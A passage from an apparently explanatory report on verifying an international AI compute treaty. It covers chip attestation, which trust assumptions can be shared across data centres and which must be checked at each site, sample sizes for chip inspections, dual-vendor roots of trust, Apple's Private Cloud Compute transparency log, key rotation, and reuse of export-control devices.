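In AGATE's general model, the verifier checks a report against a list of everything the device has really signed. A report forged with a stolen attestation key would not be on the list, so the verifier would reject it, even though it would pass a real signature check. AGATE therefore seems better suited to studying leaks and interference than the key theft that most concerns B.

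A designer can also leave an important attack off the list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses AGATE to model machines that attest to which data centre they are in. It adds no new attacks, and its proof covers only "logical" adversaries, who work through software and messages. That may be enough for a bank whose cloud provider guards its buildings. But B would have to add A's technicians and their equipment to the list, and the existing proof would no longer apply.

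## Which trust assumptions can be shared across deployments, and which must be established at each site?

All 20 of A's data centres run the same firmware on the same kind of chip. Once B has examined that firmware, it can recognise every other copy by its hash. But B cannot learn from a visit to site 7 whether somebody has opened the servers at site 8.

B can share an assumption across sites if it concerns something identical everywhere and B can easily confirm that each site has the same thing. Software meets both conditions, but a chip design meets only the first. Silicon can't be hashed, so B has to examine sample chips to find out whether they match the design.

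Other assumptions depend on who is relying on them. A and B might both accept a group of five key holders that would be useless for an agreement between B and a third state, C, because three of the five are C's allies. The parties have to settle these assumptions once for each agreement.

| Trust assumption | Where to establish it | Reason | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip design has no backdoor | Once for all | Every chip of that model follows one design | A new model or revision |
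| Reference values belong to sound firmware | Once for all | A hash identifies every copy | Each firmware release |
| The verification software applies its checks correctly | Once for all | A hash identifies every copy | Each new version |
| Only the vendor can use its root key | Once for all | Every certificate leads back to that key | Signs of a leak, or new owners |
| The key holders are independent | Once per agreement | Different parties distrust different people | A change of holder or government |
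| The rules limit what the parties want to limit | Once per agreement | Parties have different aims | Faster chips or better training methods |
| Holders release keys only under the agreed conditions | Once per agreement | The parties choose the conditions | Each release or refusal |
| The chip inventory is complete | At each site | Staff add, remove and replace chips | Deliveries, repairs and random visits |
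| Nobody has tampered with the chips or servers | At each site | One building's seals reveal nothing about another's | Random visits |
| All outgoing traffic crosses a monitored cable | At each site | Buildings have different cabling | Building work and random visits |
| Measuring devices are where B thinks they are | At each site | Somebody can move them | Continuously |

A check made "once for all" must still be repeated for each version. According to Baker and colleagues, someone has to disclose the design, confirm that it is the one in use, test it for weaknesses and fix what the tests find. The amount of work depends heavily on the size of the code. The Linux operating system has millions of lines, and people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. Some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have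 only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

The chip's speed is another shared assumption, because B uses it to calculate how much computation A's chips could have done. If the chips were 25 per cent faster than their maker claimed, a site could reach the agreed limit in 232 days instead of 290, and B would make the same mistake at all 20 sites. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning a chip to work out how many operations it performs per clock cycle.

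The assumption that finished chips match their design is hard to classify as shared or site-specific, because it can hold for one production run and fail for the next. B could sample each run at the factory, but would still have to check that A had installed chips from that run. Someone with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, because such a change involves several approvals and physical tests. A government that controlled the factory could presumably overrule those employees, but it would also have to keep them quiet.

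An agreement also needs a procedure for ambiguous results. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check could come from cheating, a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or a mistake in the evaluation software. Suppose one chip in 100,000 produces an innocent error each day. A's 200,000 chips would then produce about 730 a year. Engineers could measure that rate once and share it with everyone, but A and B would still have to agree on how much A must reveal after an unexplained error.

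Some of the work at each site is continuous. In Cankaya's design, guards and sensors constantly watch the perimeter, the people who enter, the cabling of the network taps, and any radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors check random samples of the seals, splitters and sensors. Adding sites does little to reduce the cost per site. Keeping one of B's guards on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so doing this at 20 sites would take at least 84.

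Rivals can share much less than the table suggests. Cankaya would have each state distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after an inspection, and any software it did not write and could not mathematically prove correct. A and B could still share a hash function, a written protocol and the design of a glass splitter, because each can check those for itself. A bank that accepts Intel's and Nvidia's root keys can share far more, and it leaves the site checks to its cloud provider.

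### One design with five audits, or twenty designs with one each

Suppose any chip design has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and an audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If each of A's sites used a different design, and B could afford one audit of each, every site would have a 5 per cent chance of an undiscovered flaw. There would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one site had such a flaw.

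If all 20 sites used the same design, B could pay for five independent audits of it, 15 fewer than one per site, and leave only a 0.3 per cent chance of an undiscovered flaw. But auditors trained in the same methods tend to miss the same flaws. If all five audits always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be back to 5 per cent.

A flaw in the common design would also affect every site, and A could then reach the limit in two weeks instead of 290 days. Even so, A can cheat with only one weak site, so 20 poorly examined designs would probably help it more than one well-examined design. Diversity is more useful when two different designs check the same work, because A then has to defeat both.

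Universal setups for proof systems involve the same trade-off, but if a setup is updatable, a newcomer that distrusts it can add its own secret. A state that starts using a vendor's chips, however, has to accept the vendor's root key as it is.

More people also examine a widely used design, especially if it is public. Baker and colleagues heard of a hardware security laboratory that does about 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to change them. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on existing open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security hardware, and seL4, a small operating system. An attacker can also study a public design and look for an attack that works at every site using it.

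Smaller states have the most to gain from shared scrutiny, because few of them could examine an advanced chip themselves. Aarne and Petrie expect that countries outside two rival blocs could trust a device containing a security processor from each bloc, as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to intelligence gathering, where a third country might rely on the United States and China to watch each other because each has its own reasons to catch the other.

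B can repair some shared failures afterwards. In Cankaya's system, A keeps its recorded traffic, so B can fix a flaw in the shared audit software and test the old records again. To evade the retest, A would have to anticipate what future software might look for. A flaw in the network taps would do more lasting damage, because B cannot re-examine traffic that the taps never hashed.

### How many chips does B have to examine?

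Suppose A has altered 1 per cent of the chips at one of its 20 sites, which is 100 chips out of 10,000. B does not know which site it is. If B examines n randomly chosen chips there, its chance of finding at least one altered chip is approximately

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 95 per cent when n is 299. To have that chance wherever A cheated, B has to examine 299 chips at each of the 20 sites, or about 6,000 in total.

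Treating all 200,000 chips as one pool does not reduce the number of samples B needs when the cheating is concentrated. The 100 altered chips make up only 0.05 per cent of the pool, so the chance of finding at least one in n samples is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ, and B again needs about 6,000 samples.

If A had altered 1 per cent of the chips at every site, 299 samples from the whole fleet, or about 15 per site, would be enough. B cannot assume that A spread the cheating evenly, because A decides where to cheat. If A had altered 100 chips at a single site instead, the same 299 samples would give B only a 14 per cent chance of finding one. That chance might still deter A if the penalty for being caught were ten times what A could gain, but it would not give B much confidence that A had complied.

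To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, B needs to inspect roughly three times the fleet size divided by the number of altered chips. The table compares this number with the damage the altered chips could do.

| Altered chips among A's 200,000 | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Time those chips would need for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 6,000 | 79 years |
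| 2,000 | 299 | 4 years |
| 4,000 | 149 | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 59 | 290 days |

B should therefore base its sample size on the smallest violation that matters. For the training limit, 100 altered chips hardly matter, so about 150 samples would probably be enough. If the agreement also banned the use of certain finished models, B would need the 6,000 samples, because 100 chips could be enough to run one of those models.

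These figures hold only if A cannot predict the sample, an examiner always recognises an altered chip, and each sampled chip comes from a different server. If A altered whole servers, examining all eight GPUs in each of 38 servers (304 chips) would give B only a 32 per cent chance of finding an altered chip at the affected site. B would have to open 299 servers there, almost a quarter of the total.

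Destructively testing 6,000 samples would cost $180 million per inspection, at about $30,000 per H100. Looking for damaged seals is much cheaper, so B would probably take apart only a few chips.

A flaw in the common design would be in every chip, so examining one copy thoroughly is better than examining 6,000 superficially. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest stripping a different copy of the chip down to each layer and scanning the layers at the same time. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so this would use up to $3 million worth of H100s, or $150,000 for each of A's sites. The examiners might need several copies of each layer to get a clear image, and the microscopes would add to the cost, but the examiners would not have to repeat the work at each site. A thorough audit could still miss a well-hidden change.

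### Requiring two vendors to agree

Deployments can share hardware with less exposure by accepting an attestation report only if two independent vendors' keys support it. If each vendor's root key has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised during the agreement, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04 per cent.

Apple uses a version of this in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on remote servers and is designed to keep them secret even from Apple's own staff. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported in June that the service was expanding from Apple's own hardware to Google's cloud. The new servers combine Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two roots of trust from independent vendors support the software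 attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so the announcement partly describes plans.

Requiring two signatures helps only if both cover the same fact. If Intel's key signs claims about the processor and Nvidia's signs claims about the GPU, someone who steals either key can forge claims about that component, and the second key adds another point of failure. Apple's announcement does not specify which roots cover which components. Google Cloud describes Titan as protecting the start-up process and the hardware platform, while the Intel and Nvidia features protect data during use.

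A second vendor also means more false alarms and a second set of reference values to audit. If each vendor's checking service is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of the combined checks will fail. The delay would matter to a busy website but hardly to an inspector, since Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a separate security module.

B still has to assume that the vendors will not fail together. The arrangement is a real improvement for an iPhone user worried about a dishonest engineer at one vendor. But Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American companies, and a Chinese inspector would worry about a US government order that reached all three. The second signature adds very little protection against such an order.

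### Publishing approved firmware in a log

A transparency log makes it difficult for a vendor to secretly give special firmware to one customer or site. The log's operator adds the hash of each approved release to a public list and regularly publishes a short hash summarising the whole list. Anyone who has kept an old summary can detect whether an entry it covers was later changed or removed. If the list is stored as a hash tree, proving that a release is among a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

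Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a working example, in which Apple publishes measurements of all the code that runs on its servers. Before sending a request, an iPhone checks a server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple therefore cannot secretly switch one person to a different version without also defeating the attestation. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine. For the Google servers, Apple and Google also built open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machines, so researchers can inspect it.

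Publishing the log is easy, but examining the software takes much more effort. Apple pays researchers for important findings. If A refuses to publish its training software, the public log could contain only hashes while a few agreed inspectors read the code.

The agreement would also have to require inspectors to examine new software before A ran it. Apple promised to release each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update became available. A phone user may accept that delay because a malicious release would leave permanent evidence, but B could not, since A's 20 sites could reach the limit in two weeks.

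B also has to assume that everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could keep one version for A's chips and another for inspectors, although the parties would discover this if they compared summaries. The attestation keys are a harder problem. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. With those keys, Apple could forge a report that a server was running a logged release. The objection seems weaker for the Google servers, whose hardware comes from other companies, but Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

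Even with a public log, Apple has to establish each machine's condition. It takes high-resolution images of the components of its own servers before sealing them and activating a tamper switch. When the servers reach the data centre, several teams check them again while an outside observer watches, and Apple then issues each server a certificate. Apple keeps a separate append-only ledger of the Google hardware. A treaty could use similar procedures, but someone B trusted would have to do Apple's part.

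Apple also hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so an attacker who compromises one server cannot easily direct a particular person's requests to it. B has no equivalent protection, because A decides which jobs run on which machines.

### Separate keys and planned rotation

In the invented example, A encrypts all its logs under a single key. If each site had its own key, a leaked key would expose only that site's logs. But three dishonest holders out of the same five could still open the logs from every site.

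To change that, A and B could choose a different panel of five for each site from a pool of 15 holders. Suppose three of the 15 are dishonest. If one randomly chosen panel serves all 20 sites, the three have a 2.2 per cent chance of all being on it and able to open every log. If each site has its own random panel, they have a 36 per cent chance of being able to open at least one site's logs, but almost no chance of being able to open all 20. The expected number of exposed sites is 0.44 either way. Separate panels make sense if A fears losing everything much more than losing the secrets of one site. They also require more holders, and B has to trust the procedure for assigning them.

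For attestation, AMD offers an option between one key per chip and one key for all its customers. Sakurai describes a scheme in which AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered cloud provider and derives signing keys from it for that provider's machines. A report can then be traced to the provider whose machine signed it. Both sides have to trust AMD with the seeds. Because each seed covers a whole provider, the scheme would not distinguish A's site 7 from its site 8.

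A chip could also derive a separate key for each agreement from its permanent secret and the agreement's name. Separate keys would reduce the problems that formal work on global setups has found when many protocols share one. A thief who stole only the export-control key could not sign treaty reports with it, but one who extracted the permanent secret could derive both keys. Designers would also have to ensure that the chip used each key only for its own agreement.

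Planned rotation limits how long a stolen key remains useful. If the parties replace a key every 90 days, a theft at a random time gives the thief 45 days of use on average. Rotation would disrupt a 290-day run at one site, because the thief would need several keys in succession, but it would not stop a two-week run at all 20 sites. The most widely shared keys therefore need the most frequent changes, but they are also the hardest to change because every chip and verifier has to accept the new key.

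Most of the work in rotating keys is keeping everything else up to date. TEE Anchor avoids part of this work by endorsing a permanent chip identifier instead of keys that change. If 1 per cent of A's 25,000 servers failed to install each new key, engineers would have to fix 250 machines after every rotation. B would also need to keep the old public keys to check old records. Rotation helps only if the thief cannot steal the next key too, so it does little to protect against A's own technicians.

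### Can a device installed for export control serve a treaty?

Location checks such as Fleet Intelligence may soon cover a large share of exported AI chips. Using the same equipment to verify a treaty would save money and avoid years of delay, but the equipment would have to measure what the treaty limits, resist attacks by a state, and use keys that both sides accept.

A location check could help B compile an inventory, and the manufacturer's sales records would be a useful starting point, but neither shows how much computation a chip has done. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, and that adapting them would be the cheapest way to measure computation on the chip. But engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore suggests using them for domestic regulation in the near term, while the provider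 is cooperative, and considers them the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat.

Aarne and Petrie expect similar weaknesses in most commercial security designs. Chip makers rush to release new products, and their customers have difficulty judging how secure a chip is. The security features may also be so tied to one company's processors that other manufacturers cannot easily copy them. Aarne and Petrie would still use existing technology as a temporary standard while states reviewed it or designed a replacement.

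Control of the keys is the most serious obstacle. Suppose a company in country B makes country A's chips, and B's government relies on that company's keys to enforce export controls. B could use the same signed reports to check A's compliance with a treaty, and A might agree if the reports revealed little else. But A also wants to inspect B's data centres, and there the reports are almost useless to A because B's government could order the company to sign false ones. The device can therefore support inspections in only one direction, while a treaty between rivals probably needs both.

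B could add A's public key to the device and require both states to sign the evidence. But B's company would also have to give up its sole authority over the firmware. Otherwise, it could install an update that ignored A's key.

B may have good reasons to refuse. It installed the location check to catch smuggling into A, and if A shared control of the firmware, A could block an update that made smuggling harder. An export-control device has to work even when the importing state objects, whereas a treaty device needs that state's consent. Without shared control, A can reuse at most the equipment outside the chip. For example, A could place its own landmark servers beside B's and compare the recorded times, though it would still depend on the chip's key to know which chip had responded.

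Reusing a treaty device for export controls would be easier than the reverse. If the device already accepted several verifiers, an export authority could become one of them without gaining control over the others. But Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature, so waiting for such a device would leave export controls without it for years. A chip maker building an export-control device now could leave space for a second root key and a second firmware signer. That would probably cost little during design, but if the maker fixed a single key in the chip's circuits, nobody could add another later.
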